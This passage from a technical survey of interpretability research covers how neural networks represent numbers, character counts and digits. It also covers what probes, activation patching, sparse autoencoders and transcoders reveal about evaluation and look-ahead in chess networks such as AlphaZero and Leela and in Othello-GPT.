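| $a$ modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| $a$ divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| solve $x - a = 0$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the model's own vector. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the original helix's success isn't just due to having nine adjustable quantities. But the general summary did better on the last three tasks, which suggests that the vectors contain something useful about numbers that the helix leaves out.

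How the models combine the two helices is also unexplained. In GPT-J, one of the three models, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a few feed-forward blocks in the middle layers build a helix for the answer. They suspect that these blocks use the same formulas as the modular network, but they couldn't isolate the calculation. The evidence that the model stores numbers on a helix is therefore stronger than the evidence that it adds them by rotation. The models' addition isn't exact either, with GPT-J getting 80.5% of the sums right and Llama3.1-8B getting 98.0%.

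The helix may also matter less in newer models. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) looked for the directions that carry the answer to arithmetic problems and kept only those that best matched circular patterns. Changing these directions had 84% of the full effect in Llama3.1-8B but only 23% in Gemma4-12B-it. *Close enough?* (2026) cites evidence for another method from Baeumel and colleagues, who found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in some models that read a three-digit number as a single symbol.

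### Counting characters along a curve

A program that wraps text at a fixed width keeps an integer count of the characters in the current line and starts a new line when the next word won't fit. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in such text. The model has to infer the width from earlier lines, and its input symbols don't indicate how many characters they contain.

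Gurnee and colleagues found that the average vectors for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve that lies almost entirely within six dimensions. A linear probe trained to output the count explained 98.5% of its variation, even though the vectors do not lie along a single direction. A straight line would have to be very long to keep 150 counts distinguishable, whereas a curve can bend back on itself and keep neighbouring counts apart without making the vectors much longer.

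The curve also makes it easier to compare the count with the line width. An attention head compares two vectors by their dot product. If the count and the width were numbers on a line, 42 and 50 would give 2,100, and the product would keep growing as either number grew, so it wouldn't show when they were close. On a circle, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between the two points, which is highest when they match. The head can also rotate one set of points before comparing. On a circle with an angle $\theta$ per character, its score would be

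$$\cos(\theta(w - i - \epsilon))$$

where $i$ is the count, $w$ is the width and $\epsilon$ is an offset set by the rotation. The score is highest when $\epsilon$ characters are left, whatever the width. The real curve is more complicated than a circle, but the head works in a similar way. Before its transformation, the directions for counts and widths had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, and afterwards matching pairs had a similarity close to 1. The model combines several heads with different offsets, because one of them alone gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters.

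In one test, the current line had used 42 of its 50 characters and the next word, "aluminum.", needed ten more, so the model predicted a line break. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the six-dimensional part of the vectors with the averages for other character counts, and this changed whether the model broke the line.

The count is less precise than a program's integer. Probes for its exact value were typically off by about five characters. The researchers also disrupted the prediction by inserting `@@` into the text without changing the length of the line. In listings of changes to code, `@@` marks a place where counting may need to restart. Attention heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attended to the inserted `@@`.

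### Digits on a prism

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer to multiply four-digit numbers. The training examples included the working at first, and the researchers gradually removed it. The network got every test product right, whereas one trained without the working got about 1% right. In the successful network's last layer, the vectors for the ten digits formed the corners of a pentagonal prism:

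| Angle | 0° | 72° | 144° | 216° | 288° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even digits | 0 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| Odd digits | 5 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 9 |

The face of the prism that a digit lies on shows whether it is even or odd, and the digit's angle gives its remainder modulo 5. Together, the two determine the digit. This layout suits long multiplication, where each digit of the answer is the last digit of a running sum. For example, in 7 + 8, an odd digit plus an even digit gives an odd digit, and the angles 144° and 216° add up to a full turn. The result is therefore the odd digit at 0°, which is 5, the last digit of 15.

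Nobody has shown that the network adds digits in this way, because Bai and colleagues didn't intervene on the prism. The evidence for the prism shape is better. Six wave functions, including those that form the prism, explained 99% of the variation across digits in the last layer and 84% in the input vectors. The same functions would explain about 56% of the variation in ten random values on average, so the 84% is weaker evidence than it seems. Adding the remaining waves gave a perfect fit, but ten such functions can fit any ten values.

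### What a probe for the value misses

A linear probe for "the value is 7" can succeed on a circle, a helix or a prism, because each number is a corner of the shape and a straight cut can separate it from the others. It would succeed only approximately for the character count. A researcher could train 113 such probes on the modular-addition network and read every input correctly. The input would then look like an ordinary variable with 113 possible values, for which addition needs a table of 12,769 pairs. The probes would not show that the network instead uses 20 products, four for each of its five circles.

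The missing information is in how the directions for different numbers relate, as it was for the squares in the tensor product probes. To find it, a researcher has to put the numbers in the right order. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) studied transformers that multiply modulo a prime, and found that they do this by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 4 is $3^4$ and 5 is $3^5$, so their product is $3^9$. Since $3^6$ is 1, this equals $3^3$, which is 6. When the numbers are sorted by exponent, their vectors form regular waves. As with the mine/yours labels in Othello, a simple structure can look complicated if the researcher describes it in the wrong terms.

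The Clock and the Pizza use the same circle, so finding it doesn't show which algorithm a network uses. Zhong and colleagues could tell them apart because the Pizza's scores get weaker when the two inputs are far apart on the circle. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the second network's outputs, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. Both networks compute $a + b$, so a translation could pass the tests of causal abstraction for that variable alone without showing which algorithm computed the sum.

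## Evaluation terms and look-ahead in engines and in networks

A chess program uses its board representation to score the current position and to generate the positions that could follow. A classical engine scores a position with named terms that a programmer wrote, such as mobility and king safety, and looks ahead with an explicit tree of moves. Researchers have looked for counterparts of these terms and of look-ahead in the AlphaZero and Leela networks. The inputs to these networks list pieces but not attacks, so a network that represents an attack has computed it.

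### How a program computes one term

Mobility depends on the number of squares that a side's pieces attack. For a knight, a program can look up the attacked squares in a table that holds one bitboard for each square the knight might stand on. After 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3, a simple version of the calculation for the knight on f3 goes like this:

```
squares a knight attacks from f3        0x0000005088008850
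minus those with White's own pieces     0x0000005088000040
minus those a black pawn attacks        0x0000005080000040
```

To measure the mobility of a white knight on f3, the program starts with a word that has a bit set for each of the eight squares the knight attacks. One mask removes e1, d2 and h2, where White has pieces, and a second removes d4, which Black's pawn on e5 attacks. The program counts the remaining bits (g1, h4, e5 and g5) and gets a mobility of 4. It repeats this for the other pieces, multiplies each count by a weight, adds up the results and subtracts Black's total. For rooks, bishops and queens, the program must also account for occupied squares, because other pieces block their lines. The programmer chooses both the masks and the weights.

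Other terms in Stockfish 8, the version that researchers have used most in this work, are more complicated:

| Term | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Material | a set value for each piece, which changes during the game |
| King safety | attackers near the king, and the pawns that shelter it |
| Threats | attacks on the opponent's pieces, such as undefended ones |
| Passed pawns | how close such pawns are to promotion |
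| Space | safe central squares for knights and bishops |

Stockfish 8 also had terms for imbalances between the two sides' pieces, for pawn structure and for each kind of piece. It computed most terms once for the middle game and once for the endgame, then blended the two values according to the phase of the game.

### Stockfish's terms in AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, Thomas McGrath and colleagues used all these terms, and Stockfish's total score, as targets for probes. They wrote another 116 targets themselves, many of them yes-or-no facts such as whether the player can capture the opponent's queen.

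The network has 20 blocks of layers, each of which outputs 256 numbers per square, or 16,384 in all. For each target, block and saved stage of training, the researchers fitted a linear probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games. For a target with a numerical value $c$, they chose weights $w$ and a constant $b$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \left(w \cdot z_n + b - c_n\right)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

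where $z_n$ is the block's output for position $n$. The second part penalises large weights and pushes most of them to zero, so the probe has to rely on a small share of the 16,384 numbers. The researchers scored each probe on 30,000 other positions by $r^2$, the share of the variation it explained.

Early in training, the probes couldn't predict most of the terms from any block. At around 32,000 of the million training steps, probe accuracy began to rise quickly. From then on it increased with depth and typically levelled off after the tenth block. From step 64,000 onwards, $r^2$ for Stockfish's total score was above 0.75 after ten blocks. The same probes usually did poorly on both controls, the raw input and the untrained network. A second training run gave similar results.

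Some of this computation resembles an engine's attack bitboards. McGrath and colleagues split AlphaZero's activations into components without using chess labels. One component in the first block seemed to mark diagonal moves of up to three squares, and one in the third block seemed to count how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square. The researchers interpreted these components only by inspecting sample positions. AlphaZero's convolutional network needs several layers to follow a bishop across the board, whereas a program can look up the whole diagonal.

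The probes predicted some targets poorly, such as the number of a player's pawns on the same colour of square as the player's bishop. Many of these targets involved pawns. The network may not compute them, or the sparsity penalty may have kept the probes from detecting them, since information about eight pawns is spread over more activations than a sparse probe can use.

Stockfish's threats and imbalance terms, by contrast, were easiest to recover with a linear probe from an early block of well-trained networks, and much harder to recover from later blocks. The network may use this information and then discard it, or keep it in a form that a linear probe can't recover. The match between AlphaZero and Stockfish's threats term also weakened late in training, as AlphaZero got stronger.

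A human-written term isn't necessarily the right standard for a stronger player. The researchers examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score made its largest errors. The probe favoured White more than Stockfish did in 12 of them, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore a capture like this because its search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network benefits from taking the next capture into account. AlphaZero's evaluation therefore seems to include part of what Stockfish computes through search.

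McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's estimate of the result from Stockfish's evaluation terms. Material became a useful predictor at about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at about 32,000. When they used only the differences in piece counts, the fitted weights approached the usual piece values by about 128,000 steps. These results show only a correlation between the terms and the network's output.

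The researchers warn that a probe can't distinguish a concept from something that usually accompanies it. Changing one concept at a time in the position would help, but many concepts can't be changed separately. For example, suppose a queen stands between its king and an enemy rook that can capture the queen. Moving the queen out of the rook's reach puts the king in check, so "can capture the queen" can't become false without "in check" becoming true. Researchers could change the network's activations instead, but this might put the network in a state it never reaches in play. There is also no value of $r^2$ above which a concept definitely counts as present.

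Later work extended this approach. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) looked for AlphaZero concepts that have no human name, and a 2025 study of Leela used Stockfish's terms to change the network's moves. The 2025 study concerns look-ahead, which engines handle separately from evaluation.

### The tree in a program

Suppose a program has two possible moves, A and B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The program plays each sequence on its board and scores the resulting position from its own point of view:

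```
move A     replies: +3, -2     value of A: -2
move B     replies: +1,  0     value of B:  0
```

The opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program, so each move is worth the lower of its two scores. The program plays B and stores B and the opponent's best reply as the principal variation, the best line for both sides. A tree search therefore branches into alternative moves, backs up values from later positions to earlier ones, and records the best line. A deeper search repeats the same steps.

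AlphaZero and Leela also build a search tree, in code outside the network, and usually play the move the search visited most. The studies below remove this search and test whether the network does anything similar within a single run.

### Future moves inside Leela

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a 15-layer Leela transformer with 109 million parameters. They first retrained it slightly so that it needed only the current position as input. Like Leela-CF, the network has one vector per square, so the researchers could change one square's vector without changing the others.

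The puzzles came from a set of 900,000 on the chess site Lichess, each with a single winning move and a known best line. The final set includes only those that Leela solved and a much smaller network didn't, because a simple pattern is less likely to be enough to solve them. The opponent's reply also had to be fairly obvious, which left about 22,500 puzzles. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. Counting both players' moves in order, g6 is the destination of the first move and h4 is the destination of the third.

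For each puzzle, the researchers altered the position slightly, for example by adding a pawn, so that the winning move no longer worked. They chose alterations that changed Leela's move but hardly affected the smaller network. They then ran Leela on the original position and replaced the vector for one square at one layer with the vector from the altered position, a technique called activation patching. They measured the drop in the log odds of the correct move, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability that Leela gives it.

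At layer 10, replacing the vector for the third move's destination lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential square in each puzzle, excluding that square, the first move's destination and the altered square, had an average effect of 0.55. In the example, information at h4 helps Leela choose a knight move to g6, although no piece has moved to either square yet.

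One attention head, L12H12 (head 12 of layer 12), carries some of this information from the third move's destination to the first's. Jenner and colleagues set only the weight between these two squares to zero, out of the head's 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights. This lowered the log odds by over 1.5 in more than 10% of the puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the other 4,095 weights together.

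Other heads resemble a program's attack tables. Of the 360 heads, the researchers found 22 that attend mainly along knight moves, 27 along bishop moves and 29 along rook moves. If Leela considers moving a rook to h4, the rook heads could work out what it would attack from there. To test this, the researchers blocked information from leaving the third move's destination square through the heads matching the piece that moved there. In puzzles whose best lines continue beyond the third move, this lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

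Finally, they trained a probe to find the third move. Given the first move's destination $t_1$, it scores every square $y$ by

$$\text{score}(y) = (U h_y)\cdot(V h_{t_1})$$

where $h$ is a square's activation vector and $U$ and $V$ are learned tables of weights. This copies the way an attention head compares two squares. The probe picked the right destination in 92% of puzzles after layer 12, compared with 15% on a network with random weights. A second probe then looked for the square the piece starts from. Such high accuracy is possible only because the selected puzzles have forced lines that Leela solves.

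The probe and the interventions are strong evidence that Leela represents the move it would play after the opponent's reply, and that it uses this representation. However, the selection of puzzles limits how far this finding applies. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were generally much weaker in the rest. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line per puzzle and didn't test whether Leela compares several.

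In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) sorted puzzles by which moves share a destination and found that head L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures on the first move's destination and the third move goes elsewhere. When all three destinations differed, no single head had much effect. Cruz also extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes found the seventh move's destination more often than they did on a random network, but their accuracy was low. Probes could also partly recover the opponent's moves, although changing the vectors at those moves' destinations had no clear direct effect.

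Cruz also used 609 puzzles with alternative lines. When he disrupted the squares relevant to one line, Leela often switched to the other. He concludes that it considers several lines.

### When Leela finds a move and rejects it

A program with an explicit search tree normally plays the move with the best backed-up value. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) argue in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that Leela can compute a winning line and still play a different move.

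The logit lens method gives a preferred move for each layer of the Leela transformer that Jenner and colleagues had studied. It switches off the contributions of all later layers and passes the result to the part of the network that outputs moves. In a tournament between these partial networks, the rating rose from 351 Elo for the input alone to 1082 after layer 10, and to 2268 for the whole network.

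In some puzzles, a middle layer of Leela's network ranked the correct move first but the full network didn't. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, using filters similar to those of Jenner and colleagues, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved. The solution included a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% Leela chose a quiet move instead.

The signs of look-ahead were still there. Changing the third move's destination had an unusually large effect, and probes identified that square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Removing the single weight in L12H12 also lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases. In many puzzles the change came very late: 63.4% were still solved after the last attention block, just before the final feed-forward block.

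Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe moves, and used Stockfish 8's terms to measure it. For a term $c$, they calculated how much a layer's preferred moves would change it on average:

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\bigl(c(s_m) - c(s)\bigr)$$

Here $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that layer $\ell$ gives to move $m$, $s$ is the current position and $s_m$ is the position after the move. For example, if a layer gives 70% to a move that raises king safety by 20 points and 30% to one that lowers it by 10, the result is 0.7 × 20 - 0.3 × 10 = 11. Early and middle layers favoured threats against the opponent's king and pieces, while later layers put more weight on protecting the player's own.

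The researchers then calculated which direction in the activations would increase a given preference, and shifted the activations the opposite way. Reducing the emphasis on the opponent's threats at layer 13 worked best. It raised the share of puzzles solved in a general set of 10,000 from 88.6% to 92.4%, and recovered 71.7% of the separate set of forgotten puzzles. Shifting the activations in random directions helped much less.

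This shows that a preference for safety affects these decisions, but not that it accounts for every rejected solution. Puzzles reward sacrifices and attacks, so a more aggressive network should solve more of them in any case. With the same push, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so there was no earlier solution to restore. The direction comes from the network's output, so this result doesn't mean that Leela stores Stockfish's threats term as a variable.

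The error lies in the network rather than in its training objective. Leela's network learns to copy the results of its tree search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. In 97.0% of the puzzles, the network also rated the position after the correct move higher than the one after the move it chose. But evaluating each of those positions takes a separate run of the network, which a program would provide by making the move on its board.

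### Skill and depth in Maia-3

If a network looks ahead through its layers, it might use more of them when playing at a higher level. Litman (2026) tested this in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, using MAIA-3, the Chessformer trained to predict human moves. MAIA-3 takes a player's rating as an input, so a researcher can vary its playing strength without changing any weights.

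Litman used a version with 23 million parameters and eight layers of 16 attention heads. For ratings from 700 to 2500, he removed each of the 128 heads in turn and measured how much the score of a chosen move changed. He then calculated the average depth of these effects:

$$D = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, m_\ell}{\sum_\ell m_\ell}$$

where $m_\ell$ is the total effect of the heads in layer $\ell$. The main test used forks, moves that attack the king and queen at once.

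| Forking piece | Positions | Increase in $D$ from 700 to 2500 |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 261 | 0.52 layers |
| Bishop | 243 | 0.55 layers |
| Knight | 368 | 0.88 layers |
| Rook | 238 | 0.52 layers |

The average depth increased at each of the 18 rating steps for all four pieces. The network's growing confidence in good moves can't fully explain this, because the depth also increased by 0.21 to 0.32 layers for blunders, which became less likely as the rating rose.

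The average depth $D$ can rise even when the early layers contribute as much as before. Suppose heads in layer 2 have a total effect of 2 and those in layer 5 have a total effect of 1, so that $D$ is 3. If only the layer 5 effect doubles, $D$ rises to 3.5. Litman found a similar pattern for knight forks. One head in layer 2 had a roughly constant effect, while the effects of two heads in layers 5 and 7 grew by a factor of four to eight. The layer 5 head attends along knight moves.

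These results don't show that MAIA-3 looks further ahead at higher ratings. Litman also compared the winning move in various types of puzzle with the best alternative. The extra increase in depth was 0.15 layers for checkmates in one move, 0.10 for two and 0.12 for three, so longer solutions didn't use deeper layers. The type of move mattered more than the length of the solution. The study has a single author and gives detailed results for only one size of network. Removing attention heads also doesn't measure any direct contribution from the feed-forward blocks.

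### How much of a search tree the networks contain

Of the structures in a hand-written engine, the best line has the strongest evidence for a counterpart in Leela. Leela represents the destinations of its own future moves, and disturbing those representations changes the move it chooses. But a hand-written program stores the complete sequence, including the opponent's replies, and can play through it to reach an exact position. Researchers have recovered future moves from Leela but not the boards those moves would produce. The piece-movement heads suggest that Leela works out some consequences of a future move without building the whole position.

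There is less evidence for branching. Cruz's experiments are consistent with a network that follows two lines in parallel, but also with one that ranks several first moves by other means and switches to the second when the first stops working. To settle this, researchers would have to show that the network represents two continuations in the same run and that changing either one affects the comparison between them.

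None of these studies found backed-up values. L12H12 passes information from a later move to an earlier one, as a tree search does, but nobody has shown that the information is a score or that Leela takes the lowest score over the opponent's replies. The forgotten puzzles make it unlikely that the network does this exactly, because a search that had established a forced checkmate wouldn't prefer a quiet move. About half of the forgotten puzzles that end in checkmate need only two moves by the player. Leela's external search solves forgotten puzzles when it has enough time.

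## Finding a network's variables without a prepared list

A linear probe can only find facts that a researcher has labelled in advance. Linear probes failed on Othello-GPT's discs until Nanda tried the labels "mine" and "yours", and a network may contain other variables nobody has thought to look for. Some methods avoid this problem by splitting the activations into parts first and labelling the parts afterwards. Chess and Othello are useful for testing these methods because researchers already know many of the variables the methods should find.

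### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few vectors from a long list, the dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a feature. For an activation vector $x$, the autoencoder first computes how strongly each feature is active, then uses these activations $f$ to build a copy of $x$:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e(x - b) + c), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b$$

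Training sets the weight tables $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the constants $b$ and $c$. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The columns of $W_d$ are the feature vectors, each of length 1. A dictionary for Othello-GPT typically has between 1,024 and 8,192 features, more than the 512 numbers in each activation vector.

With so many features, there are countless ways to build the same vector. Training therefore minimises the sum of two terms:

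$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the error in the copy. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most activations to zero. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The autoencoder gets no information about squares or discs. After training, a researcher examines the positions where a feature is active and tries to work out what the feature represents.

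### Nine board features out of 180

In 2024, Robert Huben and colleagues tested whether a sparse autoencoder would find Othello-GPT's representation of the board. They trained their own copy of the network and fitted linear probes for "empty", "mine" and "yours" on every square. Of the 192 probe directions, 180 had an AUROC above 0.9, and the other 12 belonged to the four central squares. They then trained an autoencoder with 1,024 features on the layer they had probed and looked for single features that also had an AUROC above 0.9.

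They found only nine, all of which detected whether a square was empty. The best feature for detecting who owned a disc had an AUROC of 0.86 and was for a corner square, where discs never change colour. Whether a square is empty and who owns a corner are the easiest facts to compute, since they depend only on who, if anyone, has played on that square.

The network in this test predicted illegal moves about 5% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the network of Li and colleagues. However, a second group got very similar results using the network of Li and colleagues, so poor training probably wasn't the main cause of the original results. After the original test, Huben and colleagues raised the count from nine to 33 by trying earlier layers and giving the autoencoder separate weights for its two steps.

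Some features that failed the test still had a clear meaning. One was active when five neighbouring squares in a line all held white discs, and less active when the five squares alongside them did. The autoencoder had found a pattern that wasn't on the researchers' list.

### Two scores for a dictionary

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) developed two scores for such tests and applied them to more than 500 autoencoders for each of two networks, Othello-GPT and a chess network of the same design. Their list has one fact for every combination of a square and a piece, which gives 128 for Othello and 768 for chess, but none for empty squares.

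Both scores treat a feature as a detector that is on when its activation exceeds a chosen share of its maximum. A detector's precision is the share of its detections that are correct, and its recall is the share of true cases that it detects. The F1 score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Coverage measures whether single features match single facts. For each fact, the researchers take the F1 score of the best feature, then average these scores over all facts.

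Reconstruction measures how well the board can be recovered from the features together. The researchers use 1,000 games to find the facts about the board that each feature detects with a precision of at least 0.95. They then rebuild each board in 1,000 other games by assuming that every fact linked to an active feature is true, and calculate the F1 score of the result.

For example, suppose three features each detect a knight on f3 in a different third of the positions where one stands there, with no false positives. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3, so its F1 score is 0.5, and the coverage for this fact is also 0.5. The reconstruction is perfect, because one of the three features is active whenever the knight is on f3.

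The table shows the best scores.

| Score | Autoencoder, untrained network | Autoencoder, trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, chess | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Coverage, Othello | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Reconstruction, chess | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Reconstruction, Othello | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The autoencoders' features contain most of the information about the board, but they usually don't represent each fact with its own feature. This also helps explain the result of Huben and colleagues, whose test, like the coverage score, measured features one at a time. Linear probes do better on both scores, so the autoencoders either lose some information about the board or keep it in a form that this reconstruction rule doesn't recover.

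The coverage score for Othello is uncertain. *From States to Dynamics* reports that the scoring code leaves out the empty squares but still divides by 192, which limits coverage to 128/192 = 0.667. If the autoencoder's 0.52 came from this calculation, the corrected score would be 0.78. But the linear probe's 0.99 exceeds the limit, so Karvonen and colleagues must have calculated at least that score differently.

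A dictionary can also preserve the network's performance without matching the researchers' list. Researchers often judge an autoencoder by replacing the network's activations with the autoencoder's copy and checking how well the network still predicts moves. Dictionaries of 4,096 and 8,192 features did equally well by this and other older measures, but the larger ones had better coverage and reconstruction.

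Some features weren't tied to one square. One chess feature was active when a rook threatened a queen, wherever the two pieces stood. As with probes, the features usually represented pieces relative to the player to move.

More recent designs haven't clearly improved on these results. *From States to Dynamics* scored eight types of autoencoder on Othello-GPT, choosing versions with about 220 active features so that differences in sparsity wouldn't distort the comparison. Reconstruction scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.94, and the highest was slightly below the best score from 2024. Karvonen and colleagues had already released five of the eight autoencoders, so this is only partly a new test.

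### Why autoencoders miss what probes can read

One explanation, which Joseph Bloom suggested in a comment on the work of Huben and colleagues, is that the sparsity penalty favours features for combinations of facts. Suppose a network stores discs on two squares along perpendicular directions of length 1, so that $x = d_1 + d_2$ when both discs are present. With a feature for each disc, both activations are 1 and the penalty is 2. A single feature for the pair can produce the same vector with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41. For five discs, the penalty falls from 5 to about 2.24.

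Each common combination needs its own entry in the dictionary, but combined features are worthwhile if the same combinations occur often, as they do in Othello, where neighbouring discs tend to have the same colour. This would explain the feature for five white discs. It would also explain why reconstruction is so much better than coverage, since a disc in several combinations has several features that each detect it only some of the time.

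Unlike an autoencoder, a probe has labels that specify which facts to separate. It can also ignore everything else in the activation vector, whereas an autoencoder has to reproduce the whole vector. If each square's contents had a separate feature, the autoencoder would need 64 active features for the board alone.

The features a dictionary finds also depend on the layer it is trained on. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) trained dictionaries on the outputs of Othello-GPT's attention and feed-forward blocks instead of on the residual stream. Many features in the first layer's outputs identified the latest move. Features for the owner of a disc appeared in the second to fifth layers. In the sixth layer, the attention block had features for empty squares and the feed-forward block had features for legal moves. An autoencoder trained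 on a late layer may therefore find features for legal moves more readily than features for the discs that make them legal.

### Transcoders

A transcoder is like a sparse autoencoder, except that it learns to reproduce a feed-forward block's output from the vector that enters the block. Its features describe what the block computes, whereas an autoencoder's features describe what a vector contains. If the features are easy to interpret, autoencoder features correspond roughly to a program's variables and transcoder features to its instructions.

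*Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) compares the two methods on a six-layer network trained on 6-by-6 Othello. Both were trained to preserve the network's predictions rather than to copy its activations. With any one of them in place, the network's accuracy on legal moves was 99.3% to 99.6%, compared with 99.62% for the original.

Zhang then fitted a decision tree to each feature, using about 700 yes-or-no facts about the position and the moves so far. The table shows the percentage of features in each layer that a tree predicted with an F1 score above 0.99.

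| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 58.1% | 16.7% | 10.4% | 4.9% | 4.1% | 1.8% |
| Autoencoder | 35.8% | 28.2% | 20.7% | 15.4% | 10.2% | 6.8% |

Many features in the early layers follow simple rules, such as "nobody has played on this square yet". In the fifth layer, a linear probe identified the contents of 98.0% of squares, the highest of any layer, but only 10.2% of the autoencoder's features matched a rule this closely. A probe trained with labels can therefore read the board accurately even when the board is hard to recognise in the autoencoder's features.

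The predictions stay almost as accurate, so Zhang attributes the unexplained features to the network's own representation rather than to poorly trained dictionaries. But many different dictionaries could preserve the same predictions, and another might be easier to interpret. The trees also depend on a prepared list of 700 facts, and Zhang estimates that 13% to 20% of the features represent something those facts don't capture well.

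### Tracing a move through Leela

Monroe and colleagues had already used transcoders on Chessformer. Lin, Jin and colleagues extended the approach to attention, which transcoders leave out, in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). They studied BT4, a 15-layer Leela transformer, running without search.

The replacement trained for each attention block has 16,384 very small attention heads. Each head brings a single number to a square from other squares, so a researcher can see where the head is active and where its information came from. The transcoders also have 16,384 features per layer. Both kinds of replacement keep only the 30 strongest features on each square instead of using a sparsity penalty. They explained more than 60% of the variation in every block's output, but a substantial part remains unexplained in some blocks.

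Three chess players, rated from about 1000 to over 2100, scored samples of features on a scale of 1 to 5 for how consistent their activations seemed. Transcoder features averaged 4.15 and attention features 3.73, compared with 2.05 for the network's ordinary neurons. The players also judged the features more complex than the neurons.

Lin and colleagues then wrote rules for selected features and checked the rules on real positions. The table shows some of the results, with layers numbered from 0.

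| What the feature detects | Layer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| An opponent's knight | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Squares the player's knight can reach | 5 | 100% | 61.3% |
| An opponent's piece that a pawn can capture | 6 | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| The destination of the network's preferred move | 14 | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| A position that is very good for the player | 14 | 89.9% | 41.6% |
| A threat of checkmate by the opponent's queen | 1 | 67.0% | 10.0% |

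The simplest features match their rules perfectly, but detecting a knight is easy because Leela's input already lists the pieces. The rules for tactics fit less well. When the checkmate feature is active, its rule holds about two-thirds of the time, and the feature is active in only a tenth of the cases that fit the rule. Lin and colleagues think that several features often share one rule, as with the knight on f3. The table can't show how typical these features are, because the researchers chose which ones to test.

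They also used the features to trace individual moves. In one position, White can give checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. Black's king can't take the queen because White's bishop on d3 protects it, and Black's rook on f7 can't take it because a knight on g7 is in the way. The network gave the checkmate a probability of 28.8%, lower than the 35.8% it gave to capturing the knight with a pawn. It gave a different queen capture 26.1%.

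Three attention features on h7 bring in information from the bishop's square. Blocking this information in all three lowered the probability of the checkmate from 28.8% to 23.4%. Subtracting each feature's contribution twice lowered it to 0.7%, but that reverses the contributions rather than just removing them.

Another feature marks squares that the opponent's rook defends. It was correctly active on g7 but not on h7. Copying its activation to h7 reduced the probability of the checkmate to 9.3%, as one would expect if the network treated the pawn as defended.

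Removing White's pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate, raised the probability of the checkmate to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn on the board but switching off the feature that detects it on g2 raised the probability almost as much, to 90.6%. This is good evidence that later layers depend on this feature for information about the pawn.

Lin and colleagues partly attribute the change to the safety of White's queen on h3, which the pawn protects. When they switched off the pawn feature, a feature for queen exchanges became 37% less active. But changing the queen feature directly raised the probability of the checkmate by only 3.6 percentage points, whereas switching off the pawn feature raised it by about 62. The queen's safety therefore explains little of the pawn feature's effect, most of which is still unexplained.

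Lin and colleagues also compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves. On average, only about 7% of the features on either list appeared on both. This suggests that the network evaluates different first moves partly in parallel, but it doesn't show that the network follows each one through several later moves.

### Concepts without a human name

All these tests compare a network's features with facts that people already know. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that human players don't have. They drew these concepts from AlphaZero's search, whereas most of the concepts in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* already had names.

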